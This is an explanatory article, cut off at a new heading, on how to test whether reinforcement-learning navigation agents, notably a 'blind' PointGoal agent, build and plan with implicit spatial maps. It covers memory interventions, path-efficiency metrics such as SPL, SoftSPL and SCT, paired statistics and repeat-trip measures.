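# Testing whether navigation agents plan with the spatial maps they learn

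## The question and the rival explanations

A navigation agent is a program that controls a simulated or real body and must reach a goal using its sensors and memory. Robots have long done this with an explicit map, which is a stored grid, graph or text description of places that an engineer can inspect and correct. A separate routine searches the map for a route. From about 2019, several research groups trained neural networks to navigate without any mapping component, and the best of these reached almost every goal in buildings they had never entered. Researchers therefore began to ask whether such networks learn to build their own map as they move around, and whether they use it to choose their routes.

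Good performance does not show that an agent holds a map or plans with one. Its network may hold an implicit map, which is spatial information about the surroundings stored in a memory not designed to hold a map, or it may follow some simpler rule. Planning means comparing possible routes using stored knowledge of the layout and choosing one, so that the choice changes when that knowledge or the goal changes. If someone locks a door on the usual way to the kitchen, an agent that plans can go through the dining room once its memory registers the locked door, while an agent that runs on habit may keep walking into the door. *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023) gives the safety of deployed systems as one reason for finding out how networks with no built-in map work.

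Two research traditions use the word "shortcut" in nearly opposite senses. For animal researchers, a shortcut is a shorter path that the animal has never travelled. Taking one is evidence for a map, because an animal that could only repeat old journeys could not find it. In machine learning, a shortcut is a rule that earns the reward without the ability the designers hoped to train. Both ideas occur in the study by Wijmans and colleagues. They treat unfamiliar direct paths as evidence that their agents have maps, and they also conjecture that maps emerge only when the task offers no "trivial" solution for training to settle on. It is clearer to call the unfamiliar path a *novel route* and the reward-earning rule a *shortcut strategy*. Following walls and heading straight for the goal are both shortcut strategies.

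### An agent that cannot see

An animal can steer by landmarks, the stars or smell, and an experimenter can rarely rule all of these out at once, but doing so is easy with a program. Wijmans and colleagues trained an agent they call "blind", which senses only its position and heading relative to where it started. It has no camera or sense of touch, so when it walks into a wall, it can detect the collision only from its position, which changes less than it should after a forward step.

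The task is PointGoal navigation, in which the agent must reach a place given as coordinates relative to the start, such as five metres north and two metres west. The agent navigates simulated copies of real houses, built from 3D scans made by other groups. At each step it moves forward 0.25 metres, turns 10 degrees left or right, or stops. It succeeds if it stops within 0.2 metres of the goal in at most 2,000 steps. Each attempt is called an episode, and the agent's memory is reset after each one. Besides position and heading, the network receives the goal's coordinates, its last action, and a signal that gives its distance from the goal over the final half metre. Wijmans and colleagues added that signal because the agent did not learn to stop reliably without it.

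The memory is a recurrent neural network. Such a network takes in one observation at a time and carries a vector of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. Since every new hidden state depends on the previous one, a trace of something that happened early in an episode can persist for hundreds of steps. The blind agent uses a common design called an LSTM (long short-term memory), whose update is

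$$(h_t, c_t) = \text{LSTM}\big(o_t, (h_{t-1}, c_{t-1})\big)$$

Here $o_t$ is the observation at step $t$, and $h_t$ and $c_t$ together make up the memory of 3,072 numbers. The design does not reserve any of these numbers for a room, a wall or a direction.

Wijmans and colleagues trained the network by reinforcement learning. In this method nobody shows the agent the correct action. The agent tries actions, a formula scores the results, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that fix how it turns inputs into actions) so that actions with good results become more likely. The formula for the blind agent was

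$$r_t = \begin{cases} 2.5 \times \text{Success} & \text{if the agent stops} \\ d_t - d_{t+1} - 0.001 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $d_t$ is the length of the shortest walkable path from the agent to the goal. The agent thus earns reward for every metre of real progress and pays a small charge for every step. The score depends on where the walls are, so floor plans do shape the training, though the agent never receives one. In the tests it receives no reward at all.

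Training ran for about two billion steps in 483 scanned scenes. The tests used 18 other scenes and 1,008 episodes, with goals between 1.2 and 30 metres away. In every episode the shortest walkable path was at least a tenth longer than the straight line, which excluded goals the agent could reach by walking straight ahead. The agent reached 95.1% of the goals, though its routes were far from the most efficient. Because the buildings were new and the agent's memory began empty, it must have gathered any information about a particular building during the episode. That makes the blind agent an unusually clean case. It is cleaner than a real robot because the simulation has no wheel slip or sensor error.

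### Four ways to reach a goal

The simplest explanation of such a record is a reactive rule, which picks each action from current sensory input. Vladimir Lumelsky and Alexander Stepanov's Bug algorithms of 1987 show how much a rule of roughly this kind can do: face the goal, walk towards it, and on meeting a wall, follow it round to the other side before heading for the goal again. The blind agent behaves somewhat like this. Wijmans and colleagues report that it spent most of each episode near a wall, although its reward favoured straighter paths. If the agent used only a reactive rule, altering its memory of rooms it had left would not change its path. However, the blind agent can detect a wall only by comparing its current position with its position a moment ago, so even a wall-following rule needs a few steps of memory, and erasing all the agent's memory would disable the rule along with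 any map.

Another possibility is that the agent has memorised a policy for one building, storing the knowledge in its weights instead of its hidden state. *Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments* (Mirowski, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) reports a possible example from DeepMind, where agents were trained in computer-generated mazes. In a small maze where the goal never moved, the best agents without memory averaged 83% of a professional game player's score. In a larger fixed maze they averaged 47%, while agents with a recurrent memory averaged 91%. Mirowski and colleagues suggested that the memoryless agents had either stored a set of reactions in their weights or learned to follow walls, and they warned that a high score at finding goals is weak evidence of mapping. They also built mazes in which the goal moved between episodes but not within them, so an agent had to find the goal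 and then remember where it was.

Wijmans and colleagues deliberately produced an extreme case. They trained a blind agent in a single building, with coordinates that stayed the same across episodes, and did this separately for three buildings. These agents learned nearly perfect shortest paths and never learned to follow walls. They reached every goal in the building they had trained in and none in a new one. Altering such an agent's hidden state should do little harm in its training building, because the weights are unchanged. The main blind agent cannot have worked this way in its tests, since every test building was new. Its weights may still hold general facts about houses, such as that a corridor has two parallel walls, and this knowledge carries over to new buildings.

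Route memory is a stored sequence of turns or places that an agent can replay but not recombine. It doesn't help on a first visit, so it is a serious rival explanation only when an agent repeats a trip. If the sequence is erased, the agent has to search again. If it is replaced with another agent's sequence, the agent should repeat that agent's walk, including the detours. A route memory need not contain much about space. The directions "left at the second door, then straight on" can bring someone to the kitchen without indicating where the kitchen lies relative to the front door, and they are useless to someone who starts from the garden.

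The last explanation is that the agent plans with a map. Its memory represents which places connect to which, and it picks a route by comparing the options. If a tester changed one item in the map, say by marking an open doorway as closed, the agent should switch to whichever route would be best if the change were true. Routes that did not use the doorway should stay the same. The agent should also be able to use the same map to reach a goal that played no part in how the map was learned.

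More than one of these explanations can be true of the same agent. It might follow walls in unfamiliar parts of a house and plan in parts it has already crossed. An average over many episodes would mix the two behaviors.

### What the animal research adds

Researchers in animal behaviour drew up a similar list decades earlier. The idea of a map in the head goes back to the psychologist Edward Tolman, who used it to explain how rats learn where food is and how they learn a maze before any reward gives them reason to show it. O'Keefe and Nadel (1979) found his version too imprecise and defined the alternatives more exactly. In their scheme, a *guidance* is a rule for approaching an object or keeping a set distance from it, such as "go to the light". An *orientation* ties a movement to a cue, such as turning right at the corner. O'Keefe (1994), in *Cognitive Maps, Time and Causality*, adds that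 guidances and orientations strung together make a *route*. A *map* is a different kind of thing, a set of places linked by the distances and directions between them. An animal with a map can travel between two places by any available path and can use the map for needs it did not have when it explored.

O'Keefe also describes an intervention that separates the strategies. Rats with damage to the hippocampus, the brain region where he and Nadel located the map, cannot learn to find a platform hidden under the surface of a pool, but they have no difficulty swimming to one they can see. Because the injury removes only one strategy, a researcher can learn far more from it than from a general decline.

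Wijmans and colleagues modeled their central experiment on a study that Emil Menzel published in 1973. In Menzel's study, a person carried a chimpanzee around and showed it where food was hidden. Once free, the chimpanzee took its own, shorter route to the food instead of retracing the carrier's steps. The design tests for route memory in particular, because an animal that remembered only the walk would have repeated it. Instead of carrying an agent, Wijmans and colleagues started a second agent with the first agent's hidden state, and the second agent took a more direct path to the same goal.

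Researchers have long disputed how strongly a novel route shows that an animal has a cognitive map. Bennett (1996), in *Do Animals Have Cognitive Maps*, argued that no experiment had conclusively shown such a map in any animal, because a simpler explanation of the novel route was always available. One common alternative is path integration, in which an animal keeps a running total of its own movements and so always has the direct line back to a place it has been. Miller (2021), in *Taking shortcuts in the study of cognitive maps*, discusses later and stronger evidence from a study that tracked fruit bats from their first flight onwards and recorded novel routes both inside and outside their home ranges. He accepts such routes as an important criterion of a cognitive map, but remarks that after more than seven decades of debate, researchers still mostly ask whether such maps exist.

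Bennett's objection applies fairly strongly to the blind agent. Wijmans and colleagues removed landmarks, stars and smells from its world, but they gave it its exact position at every step, which is what perfect path integration would provide. From this and the goal's coordinates, the agent can always get the straight-line direction to the goal. It could therefore take a new path across open floor just by heading for the goal. A new path that goes round an obstacle without first bumping into it is better evidence, because the straight-line direction contains no information about obstacles.

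Wijmans and colleagues use the word "map" for any spatial representation that supports behaviour such as taking novel routes. O'Keefe and Nadel's cognitive map is a stronger notion, which Wijmans and colleagues say has two further requirements. First, the animal must be able to reach a goal from any starting place without being told where that place is, whereas the blind agent always receives its position relative to the start. Second, the map must involve a particular mechanism in the hippocampus, including cells that fire when the animal is in a certain location. Wijmans and colleagues make no claim about how their network stores its spatial information.

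### Containing, using and planning

Researchers disagree about cognitive maps in animals partly because they define the term differently. Bennett points out that some use it for any representation of space, while others reserve it for a memory that makes novel routes possible. Three claims about artificial agents, each stronger than the last, are easily confused in the same way, and each needs its own kind of test.

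The weakest claim is that the agent's memory contains spatial information. A tester can check this without changing the agent by using a decoder, a separate model trained to predict something such as a floor plan from the agent's hidden state. If the decoder predicts better from a trained agent's memory than from that of an untrained network that made the same walk, training has taught the agent to store something about the building. But that information might never influence the agent's actions. Some of the decoded detail may also come from the decoder, which has seen many floor plans during its own training and can guess where walls are likely to be.

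A stronger claim is that the agent's actions depend on this information. Testing it requires a memory intervention, in which the tester changes what the agent remembers, keeps everything else fixed, and observes how its behaviour changes. The tester can erase the memory, limit how far back it reaches, or replace it with another agent's. If the agent then takes a worse or better path, the memory mattered. But a hidden state of 3,072 numbers holds many kinds of information, including whether the last step hit a wall, so a drop in performance after erasure does not show which kind the agent needed. Performance would also drop for an agent that relied on route memory rather than a map.

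The claim that the agent plans with its map is the hardest to establish. Wijmans and colleagues conclude that their blind agents build and use implicit maps, but they do not fully explain the mechanism, and nothing in their network's design favours planning over a map. A test of whether the agent depends on its map needs only some change in performance, but a test of planning has to predict a particular new route. The tester edits one part of the map, gives the agent a new goal, or alters the building after the agent has mapped it, then works out which route the agent should now prefer and checks whether the agent takes it. Neither result is conclusive on its own. An agent can plan correctly over a faulty map and still take a wrong turn. It can also take the correct turn without planning if it has learned to link certain patterns in its memory directly to certain turns, which would look the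 same as comparing routes on familiar kinds of floor plan. The evidence for planning is therefore stronger when the agent correctly handles a wider variety of edits and goals, especially ones for which it could not have learned the response directly in training.

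## Measuring how efficient a path is

A tester who erases an agent's memory or closes a door has to judge whether the path that follows is better or worse than before. The length of the path is not enough, because 20 metres is a good result for a goal 19 metres away and a poor one for a goal in the next room. By 2018, research groups were scoring their agents in ways that made comparison difficult, and a working group met to agree on a standard. Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, set out its recommendations. The main score they proposed is success weighted by path length, or SPL:

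$$e_i = S_i \times \frac{\ell_i}{\max(p_i,\ell_i)}, \qquad \text{SPL} = \frac{e_1 + e_2 + \dots + e_N}{N}$$

Here $e_i$ is the score for episode $i$, and $N$ is the number of episodes. The shortest walkable path from start to goal has length $\ell_i$, and the path the agent took has length $p_i$. $S_i$ is 1 if the agent succeeded and 0 if it failed. Suppose the shortest path is 10 metres in each of three episodes. The agent reaches the goal after walking 10 metres in the first and 20 metres in the second, and fails in the third. The episodes score 1, 0.5 and 0, so the SPL is 0.5. Researchers often multiply the score by 100 and report it as 50.

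The $\max$ in the denominator keeps any episode from scoring more than 1. An agent succeeds by stopping near the goal, so it can walk slightly less than the full distance to the goal itself. In the appendix to their study of the blind agent, Wijmans and colleagues print $\min$ instead of $\max$. With $\min$, a success would score 1 however long the detour, and SPL would be about the same as the success rate (SR), the share of episodes in which the agent succeeds. The study reports an SPL of 62.9 and an SR of 95.1%, so the error is evidently only in the printed formula.

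Anderson and colleagues count a success only if the agent signals that it has finished, because an agent that merely passes the goal may not have recognised it. They suggest that the agent should stop within twice its body width of the goal, but this tolerance varies between studies. It was 0.2 metres for the blind agent and 0.36 metres in *Is Mapping Necessary for Realistic PointGoal Navigation?* (2022). *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) gives 3 metres as typical for agents that follow instructions in words, and still lists SPL as a key metric. A looser tolerance turns some failures into successes and so raises both SR and SPL.

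Agents that perform very differently can have the same SPL. An agent that follows the shortest path in half its episodes and fails in the rest scores 0.5, and so does an agent that reaches every goal by a path twice as long as necessary. Anderson and colleagues give both examples. A tester who wants to know whether a map improves an agent's routes has to report SR alongside SPL to distinguish detours from failures.

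### Efficiency on successful runs

Dividing SPL by SR removes the failures and leaves the average efficiency of the successful runs:

$$\frac{\text{SPL}}{\text{SR}} = \frac{1}{N_{\text{succ}}}\sum_{i:\,S_i=1}\frac{\ell_i}{\max(p_i,\ell_i)}$$

*EffiNav* (2026), a study of robots that search for objects, introduces this ratio as a separate metric. The blind agent's ratio is 0.66. Because this is an average of ratios, it does not mean that the agent's paths were on average about one and a half times as long as necessary. For example, if an agent succeeds twice, once on the shortest path and once on a path four times as long, its ratio is 0.625, but its paths were on average 2.5 times the shortest length.

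A more serious problem is that the ratio depends on which episodes the agent solves. Datta, Maksymets and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating Egocentric Localization for More Realistic Point-Goal Navigation Agents*, trained one agent without a position sensor, so it estimated how far it had moved from only its camera images and its last action. It reached 9.9% of its goals with an SPL of 9.6, which gives a ratio of 0.97. A similar agent with perfect knowledge of its position reached 94.8% of its goals, with a ratio of 0.91. The agent without the sensor had the higher ratio even though it was plainly the worse navigator, probably because its few successes were short, easy trips that left little room for a detour.

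One remedy is to compare agents only on episodes that all of them solved. *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (Yokoyama, Ha and Batra, 2021) did this with six simulated agents. Some could only walk straight or turn on the spot, while others could steer through curves. Over all the test episodes, an agent that turned on the spot and one that steered had almost the same SPL (87.9 and 88.1), but the turning agent reached fewer goals (94.0% against 98.8%). On the 87% of episodes that all six agents solved, the turning agent took shorter paths, with an SPL of 94.9 against 91.6. However, this remedy discards the hardest episodes, where a map may be most useful.

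Despite these limits, the ratio is useful for checking published results. *Object Goal Navigation with Recursive Implicit Maps* (Chen, Chabal and colleagues, 2023) compared three kinds of memory in agents that search houses for objects such as cushions. The agent with an ordinary recurrent hidden state had an SR of 39.0% and an SPL of 11.1. An agent that stored the whole sequence of its observations reached 44.5% and 14.2. An agent whose memory was a small grid of learned vectors did best, with 47.7% and 15.1. The ratio is 0.32 for both the grid and the stored sequence, so the grid's higher SPL came from finding more objects. The figures don't show that it took more direct routes, though the extra objects may have been harder to reach.

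### The Bug algorithm as a reference point

To interpret the score of 62.9, Wijmans and colleagues compared it with the score of a simple rule, the Bug algorithm, in the same houses. An agent running this algorithm heads for the goal and follows any wall it meets around to the far side. It needs only a sense of its own position, much like the blind agent, and keeps no record of the layout. Its main difficulty is choosing whether to go left or right at each wall without knowing which way is shorter. Wijmans and colleagues removed this difficulty by adding an oracle, a routine that supplies the better direction. They call the result a "clairvoyant" Bug and treat its score as the upper limit for algorithms of this type.

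Suppose such an agent has a goal 10 metres straight ahead, and a thin wall crosses the way at the halfway point, extending 2 metres to the left and 8 metres to the right. When the agent hits the wall, it follows it round to the spot directly behind where it hit, then continues to the goal. It walks 5 + 2 + 2 + 5 = 14 metres if it goes left and 26 metres if it goes right. The shortest path runs diagonally to the left end of the wall and then diagonally to the goal, a distance of $2\sqrt{5^2+2^2}$, or about 10.8 metres. The episode therefore scores 0.77 if the agent goes left and 0.41 if it goes right. Even with the oracle's help, the agent walks farther than necessary because it goes up to the wall before turning. An agent that already knew about the wall could head for its end from the start.

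In the tests, the clairvoyant Bug reached every goal with an SPL of 46. The blind agent scored 62.9 without an oracle, so it must have been using a more efficient strategy than walking into walls and following them. Training in hundreds of scenes could have taught it better habits, such as leaving a wall earlier or turning towards the side where a doorway is more likely, so the higher score alone does not show that it had a map of the building.

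Wijmans and colleagues also cite a 2021 result from Ramakrishnan and colleagues for an agent with a depth camera, which measures the distance to visible surfaces. That agent reached 94.0% of its goals with an SPL of 83.0. The blind agent reached its goals about as often but took much less direct routes. Sight probably explains most of the gap, since a sighted agent can avoid a wall before touching it. However, the sighted agent had also trained on a larger set of buildings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sight.

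### Why SPL alone cannot reveal planning

The shortest path in the formula comes from a program that has the complete floor plan, whereas an agent in an unfamiliar building has to discover the layout as it goes. For example, two corridors might look identical from the start, but one leads to the goal, 10 metres away, and the other ends in a blank wall after 5 metres. An ideal planner can only guess. It walks 10 metres half the time and 20 metres the other half, so its expected SPL is 0.75. No other strategy would do better. A score below 1 can therefore result from not knowing the building, planning badly, or both, and SPL cannot separate the two effects.

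*StopWatch* (2026), a study of agents that search for objects, raises the related objection that using the shortest path as the standard assumes the agent already knows where the object is. It therefore also reports a score in which $\ell_i$ is the distance walked by an expert program in the same episode. The expert explores by heading for frontiers, the boundaries between the space it has and hasn't seen. This is a fairer standard for an agent that must explore, and a similar one would suit PointGoal navigation, where the agent knows the goal's coordinates but not the walls in between. However, the score then depends on how good the expert is, and if it is still capped at 1, an agent that takes a shorter path than the expert gets no credit for doing so.

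A high SPL does not prove planning either. In an empty room the shortest path is a straight line, so a reactive rule that heads for the goal scores 1. The rule does worse as the number of walls between start and goal increases, so its score depends on the choice of test episodes. Memorised routes can also score well. The blind agents that Wijmans and colleagues trained in a single building averaged an SPL of 0.99 there.

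A low SPL doesn't rule out planning either. Datta and colleagues tested a classical robot program that certainly plans. It builds a grid map from depth images, computes a shortest path across the map, and steers towards a point on that path. When its movements were exact, it reached 70.8% of the goals with an SPL of 47.8. When the simulation added realistic errors to its movements, it still reached 70.0%, but its SPL fell to 26.7. Datta and colleagues attribute the poor SPL to the hand-written rules that turn the planned path into movement. One rule makes the robot take a random action about one step in ten, in case it is stuck.

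The table compares these agents. The last three rows come from Datta and colleagues, who used different test buildings, so small differences between those rows and the others mean little.

| Agent | How it finds its way | SR (%) | SPL | SPL ÷ SR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clairvoyant Bug | Fixed rule, with an oracle's advice at each wall | 100 | 46.0 | 0.46 |
| Blind agent, new buildings | The question under test | 95.1 | 62.9 | 0.66 |
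| Depth-camera agent (2021) | Not established | 94.0 | 83.0 | 0.88 |
| Blind agent, its own training building | Memorised paths | 100 | 99 | 0.99 |
| Classical robot program, exact movement | Plans on an explicit map | 70.8 | 47.8 | 0.68 |
| Classical robot program, noisy movement | Plans on an explicit map | 70.0 | 26.7 | 0.38 |
| Agent without a position sensor | Not established | 9.9 | 9.6 | 0.97 |

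The only agent in the table known to plan on a map has some of the lowest scores, and an agent that memorised its paths has the highest. To learn anything about planning from SPL, a tester has to keep the agent and the episodes the same, change what the agent knows, and measure the effect on the score.

### Near misses, slow turns and real floors

SPL gives no credit for a near miss. An agent might take an almost perfect path to a goal 10 metres away, stop 0.3 metres short, and score 0. Datta and colleagues proposed a variant called SoftSPL, which replaces success with progress towards the goal. For one episode it is

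$$\text{SoftSPL} = \left(1-\frac{d_T}{d_{\text{init}}}\right)\frac{\ell}{\max(p,\ell)}$$

where $d_{\text{init}}$ and $d_T$ are the walkable distances to the goal at the start and end of the episode. The near miss above would score 0.97. An agent that finishes farther from the goal than it began gets a negative score, although *An in-depth experimental study of sensor usage and visual reasoning of robots* (2021) sets such scores to zero.

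The agent without a position sensor had an SPL of 9.6 but a SoftSPL of 72.6, compared with a SoftSPL of 86.5 for the agent with perfect knowledge of its position. So the agent without the sensor was mostly walking in a sensible direction and then stopping in the wrong place. For similar reasons, *Realistic PointGoal Navigation via Auxiliary Losses and Information Bottleneck* (2021) treats SPL as a guide to how well an agent tracks its position and SoftSPL as a guide to how well it navigates.

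Comparing SPL with SoftSPL is useful after a memory intervention. If SPL drops sharply while SoftSPL holds steady, the agent has probably lost the ability to tell when it has arrived, but its choice of route may be intact. SoftSPL is also ambiguous, because an agent that follows the shortest path but stops halfway scores 0.5, the same as one that reaches the goal by a path twice as long as the shortest one.

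Path length also leaves out time. An agent that halts at every corner to turn on the spot covers no extra ground, so its hesitation does not lower its SPL. Yokoyama and colleagues proposed success weighted by completion time, or SCT, to capture this:

$$\text{SCT} = S\,\frac{T}{\max(C,T)}$$

Here $C$ is the time the agent took and $T$ is the shortest time in which that kind of robot could have reached the goal. To find $T$, Yokoyama and colleagues search for the fastest route with an algorithm that accounts for the robot's top speed, its turning rate and the direction it faces at the start. The fastest route is often not the shortest, because a wide curve can take less time than a sharp turn.

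They tested two of their agents on a real robot in an apartment. The agent that could steer through curves took 48 seconds on average, against 74 for the agent that turned on the spot. The faster agent had a higher SCT, 57 against 37, but a lower SPL, 89 against 91, because its path was slightly longer, 7.0 metres against 6.8. The experiment had only 12 runs over two routes, and the difference in SPL is well within the margin of error, while the difference in SCT is not. *ADAPT* (2026), a study of robots that navigate dark industrial sites by sound and depth, adds a score based on the number of actions because SPL alone does not fully describe efficiency when an agent moves in discrete steps.

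These scores can diverge widely outside simulation. In *Reasoning in visual navigation of end-to-end trained agents*, Janny, Poirier and colleagues (2025) trained an agent in simulation and then ran it on a fast-moving wheeled robot. In a real building it reached 92.5% of its goals, but its SPL was 61.1 and its SCT only 22.4, which they report as a lower bound. In a simulated copy of the building, it reached every goal, with an SPL of 82.1 and an SCT of 64.5. The tolerance around the goal was 1 metre in the real building and 0.2 metres in the simulation, so the gap in success would probably have been larger under equal rules. Both tests used the same network, so the 21-point drop in SPL cannot reflect a difference in what it had learned. Errors in sensing and movement are more likely causes. A tester who saw only the two SPL scores might have concluded that the real robot was much worse at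 planning.

Outside a simulator that records exact positions, the path lengths in the formula are also estimates. *Mine Odyssey* (2026), a benchmark set in the video game Minecraft, acknowledges this. It computes reference paths by searching a grid of half-block squares, using a simplified model of how the player moves. It samples the agent's position only about once a second, so it misses small detours between samples and can underestimate the length of the agent's path.

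### Comparing the same episodes under two conditions

To find out what an intervention did, a tester runs the same episodes with and without it, keeping the buildings, starting positions, headings and goals identical. If the agent chooses its actions partly at random, the tester should also fix the random seed or have the agent always take its most probable action, as Yokoyama and colleagues did. The tester then subtracts one score from the other in each episode and averages the differences:

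$$D_i = e_i^{\text{with}} - e_i^{\text{without}}, \qquad \bar{D} \pm 1.96\,\frac{s_D}{\sqrt{N}}$$

As before, $e_i$ is the score for episode $i$, and $s_D$ is the standard deviation of the differences. The expression on the right gives an approximate 95% confidence interval for the effect of the intervention.

Pairing helps because some episodes are much harder than others under any condition, and subtraction removes most of that variation. Suppose episode scores have a standard deviation of 0.3 both with and without the intervention, and the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.8. With 1,008 episodes, the margin of error on the difference in SPL would be about 2.6 points either way without pairing and about 1.2 points with it.

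The formula assumes that the episodes are independent, which is rarely quite true. The blind agent's 1,008 test episodes came from only 18 buildings, with 56 episodes in each, so one awkward building could affect 56 results. A bootstrap that resamples whole buildings accounts for this dependence. The tester draws 18 buildings at random, allowing repeats, computes the average difference over their episodes, and repeats the process several thousand times. The interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of these averages.

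Wijmans and colleagues used a bootstrap for one of their measures of path difference. They used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to compare the accuracy of decoded maps. This test ranks the paired differences by size and checks whether increases outweigh decreases by more than chance would produce. Because it uses ranks, the differences don't have to follow a bell curve, and SPL differences seldom do, since every failure scores zero.

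An interval computed over episodes applies only to the network tested. Training the same design again from a different random start produces a different network, which may use its memory differently. Wijmans and colleagues therefore calculated 95% intervals across five separately trained pairs of agents for their memory experiments. Claims about a design or training method require testing several networks, however many episodes each one completes.

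Failures need separate treatment in a paired comparison. If erasing the memory makes an agent fail an episode it used to solve, the SPL for that episode drops to zero, which does not show how the agent chose its route. But if the tester keeps only the episodes that the agent solved under both conditions, the result leaves out the most severe damage. It is therefore best to count the episodes that changed from success to failure and those that changed the other way, and to report the paired difference in efficiency for the episodes solved both times, along with their share of all episodes.

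The extra measures that Anderson and colleagues encourage include the distribution of path efficiency across episodes. In a paired test, the distribution of the differences is just as informative. An average loss of 5 points could mean that the agent became slightly less efficient everywhere, as it might if the intervention had made its movements clumsier. It could also mean that nine paths in ten stayed the same and the tenth became much longer. Those few long paths are worth examining individually to check whether the agent took the route that would be best according to its altered memory.

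## Comparing first trips, repeat trips and new buildings

Before altering an agent's memory, a tester can learn a good deal by sending the agent to the same goal several times, in both its training buildings and new ones. An agent that learns the layout as it walks should take shorter paths on later trips, even in a new building. An agent that memorised its training buildings has nothing left to learn in them, so its first trip there is already short, but all its trips in a new building should go badly. A purely reactive agent should do about equally well on every trip.

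The standard PointGoal test cannot show this kind of improvement, because each episode ends at the goal and the simulator then clears the agent's memory. In studies of repeat trips, the episode continues after the agent reaches the goal. The simulator moves the agent back to the start or to a random place in the same maze, and the agent sets off for the same goal again with its memory intact.

### Measuring the improvement

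Mirowski and colleagues used episodes of this kind and reported a measure named Latency 1:>1, which sets the average time an agent takes to find the goal first beside its average time to find it again. Dhiman, Banerjee and colleagues (2018), in *A Critical Investigation of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation*, turned the pair of times into a single ratio and added a measure of their own, distance inefficiency. If an agent reaches the goal $N$ times in an episode, at times $\tau_1, \dots, \tau_N$, then

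$$\text{Latency 1:>1} = \frac{\tau_1}{(\tau_N-\tau_1)/(N-1)}, \qquad \text{distance inefficiency} = \frac{p_2+\dots+p_N}{\ell_2+\dots+\ell_N}$$

where $p_i$ is the distance the agent walks on trip $i$ and $\ell_i$ is the approximate length of the shortest path for that trip. Distance inefficiency leaves out the first trip, when the agent does not yet know where the goal is.

Suppose an agent reaches the goal at steps 400, 500, 620 and 700. Its repeat trips take 100, 120 and 80 steps, an average of 100, so its Latency 1:>1 is 4. If it walks 12, 10 and 8 metres on those trips, and the shortest paths are 8, 6 and 6 metres, its distance inefficiency is 30/20, or 1.5. The agent reaches the goal four times as fast on repeat trips as on its first, but it still walks 50% farther than necessary. Neither score would change if it then wandered for 500 steps without finding the goal again, so a tester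 should also report how often it reached the goal.

A slow first trip to the goal raises the ratio of first-trip time to return time. Mirowski and colleagues tested several agents in a maze shaped like a letter I, with the goal hidden in one of four arms and moved to a different arm in different episodes. An agent with a plain recurrent memory took 15.3 seconds to find the goal and 3.2 seconds to return to it, a ratio of 4.8. A more elaborate agent, which had also learned to predict the depth of the scene in front of it, was faster on both trips, at 8.8 and 2.5 seconds, but its ratio was only 3.5. An agent without memory hardly improved, from 9.3 seconds to 9.0. Even the large improvements required very little spatial memory, because the maze's layout never changed and an agent only had to remember which arm held the goal.

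Averaging the ratio over episodes can also make an agent with no memory appear to improve. Suppose such an agent takes 50 steps on its first trip and 100 on its repeat trip in one episode, and the reverse in another. The two ratios are 0.5 and 2, and their mean is 1.25, although the agent was no faster on its repeat trips overall. A tester should therefore expect random searching to produce an average slightly above 1. It is safer to average the times before taking the ratio, as Mirowski and colleagues did, and to report both average times.

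### Five levels of difficulty

Dhiman and colleagues tested whether an agent trained by reinforcement learning gathers information about a maze and then uses it. They simplified one of Mirowski and colleagues' designs, a recurrent network that receives first-person images and also learns to predict depth and recognise places it has visited. In each 1,200-step episode, the agent earned 10 points each time it reached the goal and 1 point for each apple it found, and lost a fraction of a point for touching a wall. They randomised the start, the goal and the maze in five levels.

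| Level | Start | Goal | Maze | Latency 1:>1 | Distance inefficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | About 1, as expected | Close to 1 |
| 2 | Random | Fixed | Fixed | About 1, as expected | Close to 1 |
| 3 | Fixed | Random | Fixed | Above 1 | Above 1 |
| 4 | Random | Random | Fixed | Above 1 | Above 1 |
| 5 | Random | Random | Random | About 1 | Large |

With a fixed goal, the agent took nearly the shortest path every time. It was no faster on repeat trips because it had learned the goal's location in training. When the goal moved between episodes, the agent returned to it faster than it had first found it, but its paths were longer than necessary. Dhiman and colleagues count this as using map information. However, the agent always trained in the same maze, so it may have stored the layout in its weights and used its hidden state only to remember where the goal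 was. Even remembering the goal was difficult in a large maze. On the same kind of task, Mirowski and colleagues' best agent cut its time from 14.0 seconds on the first trip to 7.1 on repeat trips in a small maze, but only from 15.4 to 15.0 in a larger one.

At the fifth level, Dhiman and colleagues trained the agent on 1,000 mazes and tested it on ten of them. It took long paths and did not improve on repeat trips, so it had neither memorised these mazes in training nor learned them during the episode. It therefore struggled even in mazes it had trained on.

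Dhiman and colleagues also trained agents on 10, 100, 500 and 1,000 mazes and tested them on 100 new ones. Rewards rose between 10 and 100 training mazes and then levelled off, and the researchers found no sign on either measure that the agents used a map. They suspect that the agents had learned a general way of exploring, and that 100 mazes were varied enough to teach it. Mirowski and colleagues had expected something similar, warning that newly generated mazes would strain their agents' limited memory.

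To see what strategy the agent was following, Dhiman and colleagues tested the agent trained on 1,000 mazes in two very simple mazes, each with only two routes to the goal. In the first, a square loop, the agent set off in whichever direction it was facing and took the shorter route in 50.4% of trials (±12.8). The second had a junction where the choice did not depend on the agent's initial heading, and the agent took the shorter route in 42.6% of trials (±35.1). Both results are consistent with guessing, although the second is so variable that it is weak evidence by itself.

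### Near-perfect paths without a map of the moment

The first two levels produced excellent paths, but an agent can do as well by memorisation alone. The blind agents that Wijmans and colleagues trained in a single building were almost perfectly efficient there and failed completely in new ones. Because the coordinate system never changed, each pair of coordinates always referred to the same spot. An agent's position, its heading and the goal's coordinates were therefore enough to determine the best action, without remembering anything from earlier in the episode.

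The main blind agent's coordinates reset every episode and it could not see, so it had no way to recognise which scene it was in. Wijmans and colleagues point out that even its training buildings were in effect unknown to it. This is a strong safeguard against memorisation, which a sighted agent lacks because it can recognise a familiar room.

Wijmans and colleagues changed both the number of buildings and the coordinates, so the control does not show which change mattered more. The fixed coordinates also make the complete failure in new buildings less surprising, because the same coordinates refer to different rooms there and a memorised route may lead into a wall. An agent trained in one building with coordinates that reset each time might have kept some general skill, such as following walls.

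### Agents that improve in new mazes

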